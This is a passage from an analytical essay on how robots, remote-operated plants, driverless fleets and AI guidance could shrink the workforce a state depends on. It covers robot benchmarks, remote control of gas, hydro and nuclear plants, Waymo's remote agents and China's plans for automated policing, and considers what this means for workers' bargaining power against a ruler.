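Expert operators controlling the same arms remotely succeeded every time, so the arms and cameras were good enough for these tasks and the failures came from the models. This supports Cotra's suspicion that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake similarly told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person operates it. But the operators in the test had each practiced for more than 1,500 hours, and the test used household objects, so it doesn't show whether these arms could loosen a rusted bolt.

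The result also suggests that a few skilled operators could do urgent repairs without traveling if a state put a robot arm at each remote site, even if the arms could not yet work alone. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, travel time was the main reason the state needed 50,000 technicians instead of 250.

A battery factory gets 99 percent of its cables plugged in, while ten models failed with a charger 100 times. The factory presumably does better because it repeats the same connection all day at a station built for it. The models in the test had 100 demonstrations and had to cope with different starting positions. A government could make its repairs more like the factory's work by standardizing the connectors in its power plants and data centers.

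Scores also depend heavily on the test. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) introduces a model that succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts on an older set of simulated tasks but only 7.6 percent on RoboDojo's, which still placed it sixth among 35 models. The top success rate in the RoboDojo simulation rose from 8.8 percent in July 2026 to 36 percent by December, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Expert operators managed 76 percent in the same simulation.

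### Why long repairs are harder

Most of these tests last a few minutes at most, while a repair can involve a hundred steps: isolating the power, removing a cover, labeling cables, taking out bolts, and then doing it all in reverse. If each step fails with probability *p* and no error can be corrected, the chance of completing *n* steps is

chance of success = (1 − p)ⁿ

At 99 percent success per step, a 100-step repair succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If the robot can correct a share *r* of its errors, the formula becomes

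chance of success = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 100 steps, correcting nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 99% |

Correcting nine in ten errors helps a robot as much as making a tenth as many errors in the first place. For a robot that already gets 99 percent of steps right, learning to correct its errors may be easier than reaching 99.9 percent.

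The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in every repair. If they cluster in difficult repairs, more repairs succeed at the same average error rate. Suppose half of all repairs are so simple that the robot never fails, and in the other half it gets 98 percent of steps right. It still gets 99 percent of steps right on average, but completes about 57 percent of 100-step repairs.

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on real robots. Because they gave partial credit for intermediate steps, π0.5 earned 28 percent of the points for filling a pen holder even though it never finished the task. They attribute such results partly to the way small errors accumulate and robots recover poorly.

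A mechanic doing a long repair also has to remember which cable went where. Many robot models base each movement mainly on the latest camera images. In *D²-VLA*, Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a record of its earlier observations. They tested it in simulation on tasks such as putting objects back where they had been, some with moving objects. It completed 60 percent, compared with 35 percent for π0.5, which had no such record.

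A robot has to notice an error before it can recover from it. Berman and colleagues found that newer language models are better at recognizing when a movement proposed by the robot's control network will fail. But supervision by these models made performance slightly worse overall, because they sometimes overruled good movements. It helped on tasks that the control network could not do alone. Some errors, such as snapping a bolt inside an engine block, are impossible to undo.

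A robot could also call a person when it gets stuck, as Amazon's warehouse picking robot does. A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of steps would make about 100 errors in 100 repairs of 100 steps each. If it corrects 90 of them and asks for help with the other 10, and each call takes ten minutes, one person could support about 480 repairs in an eight-hour shift. A state with such robots would still need skilled people, but very few for the number of repairs.

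### What laboratory tests leave out

Real plants are often dirtier and less well lit than laboratories, and Xinhua notes that dust and reflections can disrupt a robot's vision. Even in simulation, when Chen and colleagues varied the lighting, background, clutter and objects, the score of the model with the best overall results fell from 22 points to 1.6.

The tests also differed in access. The connector tests used ports the robot could easily reach, while Rivière and Denain chose the PC case because cramped spaces and poor visibility are common in real cable work. A robot that can plug in a cable on an open bench may not be able to fit its gripper between two pipes or see past the gripper once it is there.

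The force needed to move a worn part varies. A corroded valve, for example, may stick and then suddenly give way. Roboticists told Quanta Magazine that most current models learn positions, not forces, and that robots often make up for this by moving slowly. Slow movement protects delicate parts, but it doesn't indicate how hard a robot can push a stuck valve before the stem breaks. The valve is a practical example of Brooks's objection that the training data lack touch.

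None of the tests above begins with an unknown fault. The robot is told to plug in the charger, whereas a technician often has to find out what is wrong. The tests may therefore understate what AI can do, because diagnosis depends more on reasoning than on dexterity. A language model trained on every manual and service report could suggest causes that a mechanic has never seen. But some diagnoses require taking the machine apart, so poor manual skill can limit diagnosis too.

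The tests also measure whether a robot finishes a task, but rarely how long its work lasts. A cable that a robot has not fully plugged in may pass inspection and come loose a month later.

Developers have made some progress on harsher conditions. Rivière and Denain report that software from the company SkildAI can keep a robot going despite jammed motors or missing limbs. Such a robot could finish a shift before anyone repaired it. But moving from a good demonstration to dependable service can take a long time. Holson pointed out to Scientific American that Waymo had cars driving on public roads in 2009 and that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

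### Untrained people with AI instructions

The robots in these tests lack manual skills that almost any novice has, such as plugging in a charger, feeling when a screw is tight and picking up a dropped screw. An AI that sees through a head camera and speaks through an earpiece would have to tell the novice what is wrong, which part to remove and when to stop.

There is much less evidence on novices doing real repairs than on robots. Gürerk, who took part in field experiments with workers wearing augmented-reality headsets for an industrial repair task, notes a lack of field studies of such devices in industry. These headsets overlay instructions on what the wearer sees. Most show a fixed procedure, so studies of them test whether a novice can carry out instructions but not whether an AI can work out the right ones.

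Experiments suggest that augmented reality can shorten maintenance tasks, especially for inexperienced people switching to a new task. In construction tasks, detailed overlays helped both novices and professionals more than paper plans did, although professionals made no fewer errors and some participants found the display distracting. But people who learn quickly from a headset may be less prepared to work without it than people who have studied written instructions.

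Conversational AI assistants can also help find faults. In a trial, 20 people used one to diagnose and repair an electric bicycle. They repaired components and rated their satisfaction at 87 out of 100. These results give little indication of how many would have succeeded with only the manual. To reliably detect a rise in success from 50 to 70 percent, a trial would need about 90 people with the assistant and 90 without it.

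*Evaluating Generative AI as a Real-Time Troubleshooting Assistant in Practical Electronics Training* (2026) describes vocational students who depend so much on their instructor that they create bottlenecks in the workshop, which gives schools a practical reason to try AI assistants. A ruler short of technicians would have the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers compared students who had an AI assistant with a conventional group, but did not assign students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

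AJMC's *How the Human Touch Boosts AI Surgical Training* describes a randomized trial in which medical students practiced brain surgery in a virtual simulator. Some got feedback from an AI tutor, and others from a human instructor who could see the AI's measurements of their errors. The students with a human instructor performed and transferred their skills better. This suggests that an experienced person can still add something to an AI tutor's feedback when the skill is manual, though it doesn't show that the AI tutor was useless, since both groups benefited from its measurements in some form.

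Part of that advantage may be temporary. Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has performed brain surgery on mice hundreds of times, told Nautilus that people can't really explain how to aim well. Sometimes she just sees that the instrument should go further to one side, and she can tell a student to move it even if she can't say why. An AI trained on recordings of many operations and their results could learn to give the same correction.

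Welding, fine soldering and work on live high-voltage lines would be harder to hand over. An AI can tell a novice where to weld but cannot give them a steady hand, and a novice who misunderstands an instruction near a live cable may be killed. Many other repairs consist of movements that most adults can already make, such as opening a panel or swapping a circuit board, and the scarce skill is knowing which board to swap.

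A convincing trial would test technicians, novices with AI and novices with only a manual on the same faults. Some of the faults should be new to everyone, including the AI's developers. The researchers should also check the machines a month later, because in the Alibaba experiment, faster diagnosis did not lead to more lasting fixes.

### Needing hands but not experts

Suppose a state's robot fleet needs 2,000 hours of human repair a day, as in the earlier example, which is work for 250 skilled technicians. If novices guided by AI could do 95 percent of that work but took twice as long, the state would need 475 novices and 13 experts a day. The total workforce would nearly double, while the number of experts would fall by about 95 percent.

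That would weaken workers' power to bargain with the ruler. Training successors to 250 striking technicians could take years, but if 475 novices went on strike, the government could hand their headsets to soldiers or conscripts. The cameras that let an AI guide the work would also record anyone who worked slowly or damaged a machine on purpose.

Even with excellent instructions from an AI, the ruler would still need people to do the work, and would have none if most of the population refused, as in the general strikes that Sharp and Mitchell had in mind. But a ruler who could use almost any able-bodied adult would need only a small loyal minority. In a country with 100,000 soldiers, fewer than one in 200 of them would be enough to replace all 475 novices.

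The 13 experts would keep some leverage, because they would handle the faults that the AI and the novices could not. Their leverage would be greatest if the guidance system failed. If a blackout cut off the data center that runs the AI, the people sent to restore the power would lose their instructions, and those who had always relied on a headset would know little about the equipment. A government could reduce this risk by keeping a smaller AI model on portable computers at each site, with enough battery power to last through the repair.

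## Power plants, mines and offshore platforms run from a distance

Most robot tests last a few minutes, but some industrial sites have run for decades with few or no people on them. Companies control these sites from remote operation centers, control rooms that can be more than a thousand kilometers away. Comparing the sites shows which jobs disappear when the controls move off site and which remain on site.

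### How a remote operation center works

In 2017 the Norwegian oil company Equinor, then called Statoil, began running its Valemon gas platform in the North Sea from an office in Bergen. Gjertsen (2016), in *Remote operation of Valemon*, described the plan, which has the main features of a remotely run site:

1. Sensors measure pressures, temperatures and flows, and more than 150 cameras take the place of an operator walking around to look.
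2. Controllers on the platform make the constant small adjustments, such as opening a valve slightly when the pressure rises.
3. Two communication routes, separate from other networks, carry the readings to shore and the commands back.
4. Operators on shore use the same screens as they would on the platform. They start equipment, stop it or change its settings.
5. If the link to shore fails, the platform shuts itself down.
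6. When something needs hands, a crew travels out.

A second communication route greatly reduces downtime. A route that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such routes that fail independently are both down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year.

Automatic shutdown protects the platform but also stops gas production. A company can accept that at one site, but a government could not let all its power plants shut down at once. Engineers can design gas-fired power plants to run for days or even weeks without local or remote support, though, according to an industry article in Power Magazine.

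### From full crews to empty sites

The table runs from sites with a full crew to sites that are normally empty.

| Site | What a distant control room does | Who is on site | How often crews visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US nuclear plants | Nothing | Licensed operators and many other staff | Always there |
| Ivar Aasen oil platform, Norway | The work of four operators | Most of the original 70 or so people | Always there |
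| Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine, Australia | Controls more than 50 trucks | About 400 people at a time | Always there, in stints of four to eight days |
| Leipheim gas plant, Germany | All operation | A small maintenance team | Not reported |
| Valemon gas platform, Norway | All operation when the platform is empty | Nobody for four weeks in six | Two weeks in six |
| A group of hydropower plants | Routine operation | No maintenance staff of their own | Weekly, with a full overhaul every two years |
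| Munin platform, Norway, due to start in 2027 | All operation | Nobody | Planned campaigns |

Moving a platform's control room to land may do little to reduce the number of people offshore. Offshore Engineer's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land* reported that about 70 people worked on the Ivar Aasen platform before the move, only four of them control room operators. Aker BP, which runs the platform, said in *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim* that the rest of the offshore staffing would stay the same, so the number of people offshore could have fallen by 6 percent at most. The platform also kept an identical control room and some people trained to use it.

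Rio Tinto has automated much more of the work. It runs 17 iron ore mines in Western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. According to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, the mines have more than 360 driverless trucks and about one controller for every 25 of them. At that ratio, two controllers could look after the 50 trucks at Greater Nammuldi. The site has 400 people and would need about 100 more if each truck had a driver on both a day and a night shift, so driverless trucks have cut its workforce by perhaps a fifth. People still operate excavators, loaders and bulldozers, and repair what breaks. In one accident, a driverless train hit a broken-down train that a crew was repairing, but the workers got out in time.

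The Perth center needs many people besides its truck controllers. NZ Herald's *Pilbara mining all by remote* reported that the center opened with 200 controllers and schedulers and more than 230 planning and support staff. Rio Tinto told the BBC that nobody had lost a job because of automation. Some truck drivers became controllers, while others learned to operate different machines or drove trucks elsewhere. Shane Roulstone, who represents mineworkers in the region, expects job losses once there are fewer places to move people to.

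Valemon went further, with no one on the platform most of the time. Gjertsen's plan called for a maintenance team of 17 to spend two weeks there in every six, with a team of five available for unplanned work. The plan eliminated two of the three crews that would otherwise have taken turns offshore. If all three had 17 members, the offshore workforce would have fallen by two thirds, from 51 to 17. But Equinor's *Norway's first platform to be remotely-operated from land* (2017) lists 14 operators in the Bergen control room. Including them, the total would have fallen by only about 40 percent, to 31. This total still excludes staff on Kvitebjørn, a neighboring platform, who approved work permits and handled emergencies.

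Gjertsen called Valemon a simple plant, so a complex one might need more visits. Designers can further reduce the need for visits by planning for an empty site from the start. Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026) describes a group of fields that Aker BP plans to run from Stavanger. One of its platforms, Munin, has no living quarters, lifeboats or helicopter deck, so nobody has to maintain them. Engineers chose materials and equipment that rarely need attention. During maintenance campaigns, workers will live on a ship and walk across a gangway to the platform. The whole area is 60 kilometers long and has only 42 cabins.

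### Gas, water and sunlight

Remote control suits gas plants that run only when demand is high, because a full crew would spend much of its time waiting. Power Magazine reports that the 300-megawatt plant at Leipheim has had no on-site operators since it opened in 2023. Staff at a center 150 kilometers away run it, and a few maintenance technicians work on site. According to Yokogawa's *Unified Operator Interface Solution Enables Remote Operation*, the owner of an Australian plant had ordered a system in time for the summer of 2002 to run up to 12 gas turbines from Melbourne, more than 900 kilometers away.

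Hydropower plants have gone without permanent crews for even longer. NS Energy describes a group of plants whose owner decided, after a review in 1997, to stop keeping maintenance staff at each one. Mobile crews would visit weekly for basic tasks and shut each plant down every two years for more extensive work. Crews were also to look for the causes of faults instead of applying quick fixes, since a recurring fault means another trip. A center in Ontario, Canada, took over eight hydro plants with 48 generating units. *Low cost operations centre for eight small hydro plants in Canada* reports that this ended the need for local operations staff and paid for itself in less than five years.

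Solar farms can go without permanent staff too, because most of their parts don't move. Technicians still have to visit to replace electrical equipment, clean the panels and cut back plants that shade them.

Owners have been slow to use remote control even where it works. Russia opened its first remote center for a group of hydro plants only in 2026, and the three plants have a combined capacity of just 55.4 megawatts (www1.ru, 2026). International Water Power's *Beyond automation* describes plants at some dams in the United States that each have five full-time operators, with somebody on duty at all hours. If the computer system fails, the operators can run the plant from control boards on site. If the plant were empty, someone who knew how to use the boards would have to get there first.

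### Nuclear plants and the law

The crew a nuclear plant needs depends on the law as well as the machinery. *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how the agency came to set minimum crews. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a plant needed one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator who could be on call elsewhere. In 1983 the NRC required a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on every shift, enough to handle emergencies as well as normal running. Its criteria for large plants also call for enough licensed staff to cover five shift rotations, so each post needs at least five people.

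The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new Part 53 rules let a company propose its own minimum crew and ask to run several reactor sites from one control room. They took effect on April 29, 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). The rules are loosest for reactors that would stay safe in an accident without any human action. These plants can use operators with a general license instead of the traditional individual license, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that these operators qualify on a reactor design. That could make it easier to replace them with operators from other plants of the same design.

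Even so, Part 53 still requires people. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* says operators of these reactors must monitor them continuously, be able to shut them down from their own location, and be able to send out maintenance staff promptly. The plant must also have access to someone with engineering expertise for situations that the operators' procedures and training don't cover. The company's staffing plan must provide for maintenance, fire brigades and security.

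In April 2026 the NRC proposed further rules for very small reactors. Its *Proposed Part 57* would permit remote and autonomous operation and replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine. A large modern reactor produces 60 times as much power as a microreactor, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*. If one person at a time could watch 60 microreactors, five people working in shifts could control as much power as a large reactor produces, though the 60 sites would still need repairs and protection.

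That remains a proposal. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, lists remote and autonomous operation among the points on which the NRC asked for comments. The rule was not yet final in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on a different rule as the first major change under the same executive order. No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the NRC made its proposal.

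Legal staffing minimums reflect what regulators learned from a serious accident, and do not show how few people a plant can technically run with. A dictator could abolish them, but would be taking a risk that might not become apparent for years.

### The grid

A grid connects all these plants and depends on very few people to keep supply and demand in balance every second. When COVID-19 reached New York in March 2020, NYISO, which runs the grid for the state's nearly 20 million people, feared losing its operators to illness and asked them to live at work. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) reports that 31 operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers volunteered. They lived in trailers at two control centers for eight weeks. One center ran the grid by day and the other by night. Only seven of the volunteers were on duty at a time, according to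 Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*.

Replacing the grid operators would have been difficult. In Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators*, operations manager Jon Sawyer said that new operators need months of training on software that displays tens of thousands of readings, updated every six seconds. Many operators had previously run reactors on nuclear submarines or worked in air traffic control. They also have to anticipate the next thing that could go wrong and plan for it.

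But New York had a backup for these 31 operators. If both control centers had failed, two large utilities would have taken over, and they practiced for this every year. WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic* reported that one of them, National Grid, housed about 200 of its own control staff. Power Magazine reported that California's grid operator had isolated critical employees and that PJM, which runs the mid-Atlantic grid, was ready to provide food and shelter on site.

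A ruler could copy this arrangement to keep vital staff away from strikers and protesters. Richard Dewey, chief executive of New York's grid operator, said that it could continue indefinitely. But the staff were volunteers who wanted to keep the power on, and their families could visit them at the gate every Thursday. An operator working under guard could do damage by ignoring a warning, and a guard who didn't understand the screens would not notice. Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, under Russian occupation, is a later example of such a site run under armed control. For a grid like New York's, a ruler might do better to train a second team of 31, which would be cheap for a state and would make a strike by the first team less dangerous.

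Line crews are different because their workload varies so much from week to week. Suppose a storm breaks 2,000 poles and a crew of five can replace four a day. The repairs take 500 crew-days, so finishing in ten days requires 50 crews, or 250 people. If such a storm comes once a year, the same work spread evenly over the year would occupy only about seven people. Utilities handle these peaks by borrowing crews from places the storm missed. A government using robots for this work would need enough for the worst storm, and they would have little to do the rest of the time unless they could also do other jobs.

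Power plants have similar peaks during planned overhauls, when traveling contractors take large machines apart. Suppose a state has 100 gas plants, each with five permanent technicians, and every two years each plant brings in 60 contractors for 30 days. The contractors' work adds up to 180,000 days, enough to occupy about 247 people every day for two years. Counting only the 500 permanent technicians would miss about a third of the workforce.

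### Work that moves to other companies

Contractors and manufacturers have also taken over some of the daily operation. Siemens Energy's *Remote Operational Center* describes plans for its engineers in Newcastle to run three gas plants for the British power company Drax. Each can supply about 150,000 homes. IHI Power Services runs clients' plants from its California headquarters, according to Pumps & Systems' *IHI Power Services Opens New Remote Operating Center* (2021). A job notice from another contractor, NAES's *Control Room Operator (CRO) / Remote Operating Center (ROC)*, describes a control room in a Californian power station where operators also run three other stations and their batteries.

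Repair can move to outside firms in the same way. The Swiss company Hydro Exploitation offers plant owners the support of more than 70 engineers and a standby service at all hours (*Operation and maintenance of hydroelectric facilities*). A dam with no engineers of its own may therefore depend on a large team that serves many dams. Sharing experts saves labor because no plant has to employ someone who is idle most of the time.

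A ruler can use the police to compel domestic contractors to keep working, but a foreign manufacturer can stop sending engineers or disconnect its control room. A state could insist on running its own control centers if it could hire or train people who know the machines as well as the manufacturer does.

### Fewer people with more at stake

Concentrating control in one room makes each worker's absence more disruptive. A controller in Perth who walks out could stop 25 trucks, whereas a driver would stop only one. Valemon produced about 60,000 barrels of gas and condensate a day with two operators on duty in its onshore control room. Hepsø, in *MultiKon*, writes that the business case for such rooms depends on how many platforms each room can safely control, so companies have a reason to keep adding platforms to each room.

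The same concentration makes the operators easier to watch, because they sit in one building and the software can record every command. A Rio Tinto job notice for a truck control supervisor describes a team of up to 20 controllers, few enough for one loyal supervisor to know personally. Maintenance crews are much harder to supervise because they travel between remote sites and often understand the equipment better than their managers do. A technician who says a turbine needs another week of work may be the only person there who can tell whether that's true.

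Remote operators may also have too little or too much to do. Gjertsen asked whether the work on shore would be tedious, the problem Bainbridge described in people who monitor automated plants. Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, warned that the workload could overwhelm controllers at Rio Tinto. A control room can have both problems if many sites that are usually quiet develop faults on the same day, for example during a heat wave. A government that had cut the staff to what an average day requires would then have too few operators.

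AI could take over part of their work. Aker BP plans to use AI for maintenance and planning at Yggdrasil from the first day and hopes eventually to make the fields largely autonomous. In principle, the control room in Stavanger can already start, run and shut down the whole plant without anyone offshore touching the equipment. But Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, examined the project in May 2026 and reported four breaches of its requirements (Havtil, 2026). One concerned how Aker BP had checked that automated sequences worked properly, and another how far employees took part in digital projects. The company had until the end of August to explain how it would fix the breaches.

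If AI replaces control room operators, it will probably do so before robots replace repair crews, because operators already work by reading screens and sending commands. That sequence would favor a ruler, since a strike by grid operators takes effect much sooner than one by repair crews.

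## The people behind driverless vehicles, automated ports and drones

A technician has to travel to a broken turbine, but a driverless car due for repair can usually drive itself to the mechanic. A state with large fleets of vehicles and drones could therefore avoid much of the cost of keeping workers near every machine. One way to compare such fleets is to count the people employed per machine in service, including remote helpers, mechanics, cleaners, loaders and planners.

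### Robotaxis and their attendants

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). When the software needs help, such as with getting around an obstacle, it sends a request, and the next available agent answers within seconds. The agents do not drive, and the software can reject their advice. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour that an agent worked.

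Waymo has 70 agents on duty at one time, but Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports this as the total number it employs. If it takes about five people to staff each post around the clock, Waymo needs around 350 agents, or 0.12 per car. Remote specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks on American roads, work 12-hour shifts three or four days a week (Aurora, 2026), which implies a similar number of people per post.

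It is harder to establish how much the cars depend on these agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often agents step in. In its letter to the senator, Waymo said only that requests per mile have fallen and that the software resolves most of them before an agent answers.

More people work in the depots. Jalopnik reports a fleet of over 3,800 cars in 14 cities, with about 70 staff at each depot. If each city had one depot, there would be about 980 depot workers, or 0.26 per car. The true figure is probably higher, because the San Francisco Bay Area alone has several depots. An average of two depots per city would mean 0.52 workers per car.

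The table compares these estimates with other vehicles. It assumes five people for each round-the-clock post and counts only the jobs listed.

| Machine | Jobs counted | People employed per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxi, on the road 16 hours a day | Drivers | 3.3 |
| Waymo robotaxi | Remote agents | 0.12 |
| Waymo robotaxi | Depot workers | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| Mine truck with a driver, running day and night | Drivers | 5 |
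| Rio Tinto's driverless mine truck | Controllers | 0.2 |

Waymo therefore needs perhaps 0.4 to 0.6 people per car for these two kinds of work. In its letter, Waymo also mentions electricians, security guards, facilities managers and professional drivers who test the technology, and refers to "thousands of jobs" in all. If that means 3,000, the total is about one person per car. An ordinary taxi needs mechanics and cleaners as well as drivers, so automation still removes most of the work.

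### Who the depot workers are

A depot worker told the Bay Area Current that the job was to check that cars were parked in the right place, recharge them, collect their data and fix technical problems. Other workers cleaned up after passengers. According to Jalopnik's account of the interview, a contractor, Transdev, employed the worker for $29 an hour. New staff got a week of training and learned which depot to go to only two hours before a shift. A ruler could train replacements for such workers quickly, and people who keep changing workplaces would find it hard to organize.

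Mechanics and the technicians who calibrate sensors are probably harder to replace. Waymo pays for technician scholarships and has worked with Bronx Community College on an automotive program, according to *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026). Aurora supports a course in Dallas that covers diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair.

Waymo already no longer has to pay people to move cars around its depot lot. Understanding AI's *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off* describes cars that drive themselves to an open charger and display a low-battery icon, so that a technician can plug them in. All ten robot models in the RoboDojo test failed to plug in a charger, but a depot could install a machine built for that one task and have cars always stop in the same position.

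Work on the street is less predictable. Passengers sometimes leave a door open, and Fortune (2026) reports that gig workers paid to close the doors can spend up to an hour looking for the car. Several cars ran out of battery during gridlock in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. These are examples of the small, scattered tasks that Lee expects to outlast the rest of a job. They take almost no skill, but someone has to be nearby to do them.

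Companies are trying to avoid sending workers to some stranded cars. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote operators can, as a last resort, drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles per hour to get it out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used it only in training.

### When hundreds of cars need help at once

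A ratio of one agent to 43 cars works as long as the cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's (2026) account to California's utilities regulator, its software treats a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that the car can go. This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

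A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each request takes an agent 20 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 210 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends a request every half hour, the agents get 100 a minute and are idle about half the time. Now suppose the 829 cars that drove in the blackout area that day were all there at once and each sent a request every three minutes, while the other cars still sent one every half hour. The agents would get about 350 requests a minute, and after the first minute about 140 cars would be waiting.

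Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary traffic caused some of them. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at most 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car. Emergency workers moved two cars themselves.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation from agents. An automated state could learn from its failures in the same way, but it would have to survive each new kind of failure first. Opponents might also cause such a failure deliberately, for example by cutting the power to a district just before a protest.

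A strike by the agents would have a slower effect, because the cars can drive without them most of the time. If each car averaged one situation a day that it could not resolve alone, half the fleet would be stuck after about 17 hours. Waymo could also move the work between its centers in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, because the system automatically reassigns requests if one center fails. If all the agents in one country walked out, the remaining half would each have to cover about 86 cars. The American staff would be harder to replace, since only they deal with collisions, the police and towing.

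Agents could also do damage by giving bad advice, even though the software was able to reject it. According to Markey's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

### Construction zones

Remote help is useless if the software doesn't detect that the car needs it. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes these events). Waymo then stopped all its freeway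 rides, which it had offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after more than a dozen similar incidents, recalled its software and resumed later in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two possible causes. The software could fail to recognize a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Since all the cars had the same software, the recall covered 3,871 of them, according to an NHTSA letter (2026). A fault in shared software can take a whole fleet off the freeway, rather than affecting one car as when a human driver misreads a set of cones.

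The suspension did not stop Waymo's rides on city streets, and the company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A dictator might accept the remaining danger and keep the cars on the freeway. But people repair the roads in construction zones, and driverless machines that endanger repair crews, as Rio Tinto's train did, make that work slower or more expensive. While Waymo works on a solution, it tests its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so each of these cars again needs one person while moving.

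### Trucks, ports and military drones

Remote specialists can send guidance to Aurora's driverless trucks but cannot steer them, and a truck can pull off the freeway if no specialist responds. Some of the specialists used to drive trucks for the company. Driverless trucks still need loading, fueling and roadside repairs. Truck drivers often do some of this work, such as checking the tires or tightening a strap, so a company that removes the driver has to give these tasks to someone else or redesign the truck.

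Automated container terminals have a similar division of labor. Driverless carriers and cranes move containers around the yard, but people usually still fasten the containers to the ship with rods and locks. Suppose a terminal has ten ship cranes, each needs four of these workers at all times, and it takes five people to keep each post filled around the clock. The terminal then needs 200 of them, or 20 per crane. Even if the yard had 100 driverless carriers and needed only 50 people to maintain them, a strike by the 200 would stop ships from leaving. The average of 2.3 people per machine across all 110 machines would not show which workers have this leverage.

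Military drones can need more people than the aircraft they replace. A large drone such as the American Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground. Keeping one in the air day and night would take five people for each of those posts, plus mechanics, a crew to launch and land it, and analysts to study its video. AI could take over much of the flying and analysis. If one person could supervise 20 drones at a time, five people working in shifts could cover all 20, or 0.25 people per drone instead of ten. The mechanics' work would stay the same, and they would become most of the workforce.

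Ukraine and Russia use huge numbers of small attack drones, many of which explode on their target and need no repair afterward. Technicians in workshops near the front still assemble the drones, fit explosives, change radios to get around jamming and repair the drones that return. If a ground robot carrying supplies breaks down under fire, the army has to abandon it or send someone to get it.

### China's plan for surveillance with few people

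*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that the Chinese Communist Party wants a policing system "staffed" by AI, working through drones, driverless vehicles and humanoid robots. Weber describes the existing system as costly, corrupt and labour-intensive. Police officers visit dissidents at home and check that internet cafés record people's identity cards. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber quotes, thinks that millions of informers matter more to the regime than cameras or AI.

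Parts of an automated state exist. In March 2025 the police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot, Bin Xiaoxin, as part of a network of drones, driverless cars, and two- and four-legged robots. That month, the computer company Lenovo introduced a city management system in which one AI program directs others and carries out decisions as well as suggesting them. Robots may identify suspicious behavior but may not arrest anyone, and people still set the goals and approve important decisions.

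Weber mentions maintenance only briefly. The robots will need time to recharge and be repaired, and the plan is to have enough of them to patrol at all hours anyway. The number required is

robots per post = 1 ÷ share of time a robot can patrol

Suppose a robot patrols for two hours, charges for one, and spends 5 percent of its time under repair. It can patrol 63 percent of the time (2/3 × 0.95), so covering 1,000 posts takes about 1,580 robots. Covering the same posts with human officers would take 5,000 people. At 0.6 workers per robot, the higher estimate for Waymo, about 950 people could look after the robots. Humanoid robots probably break down more often than cars, but even three workers per robot would be slightly fewer people than the human officers needed.

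Lian's point that a regime's enforcers can disobey applies to an officer who is told to beat a protester. A worker who charges robots in a depot may never see the protester and could find it easier to keep working, but that worker handles many robots a day and could disable them all.

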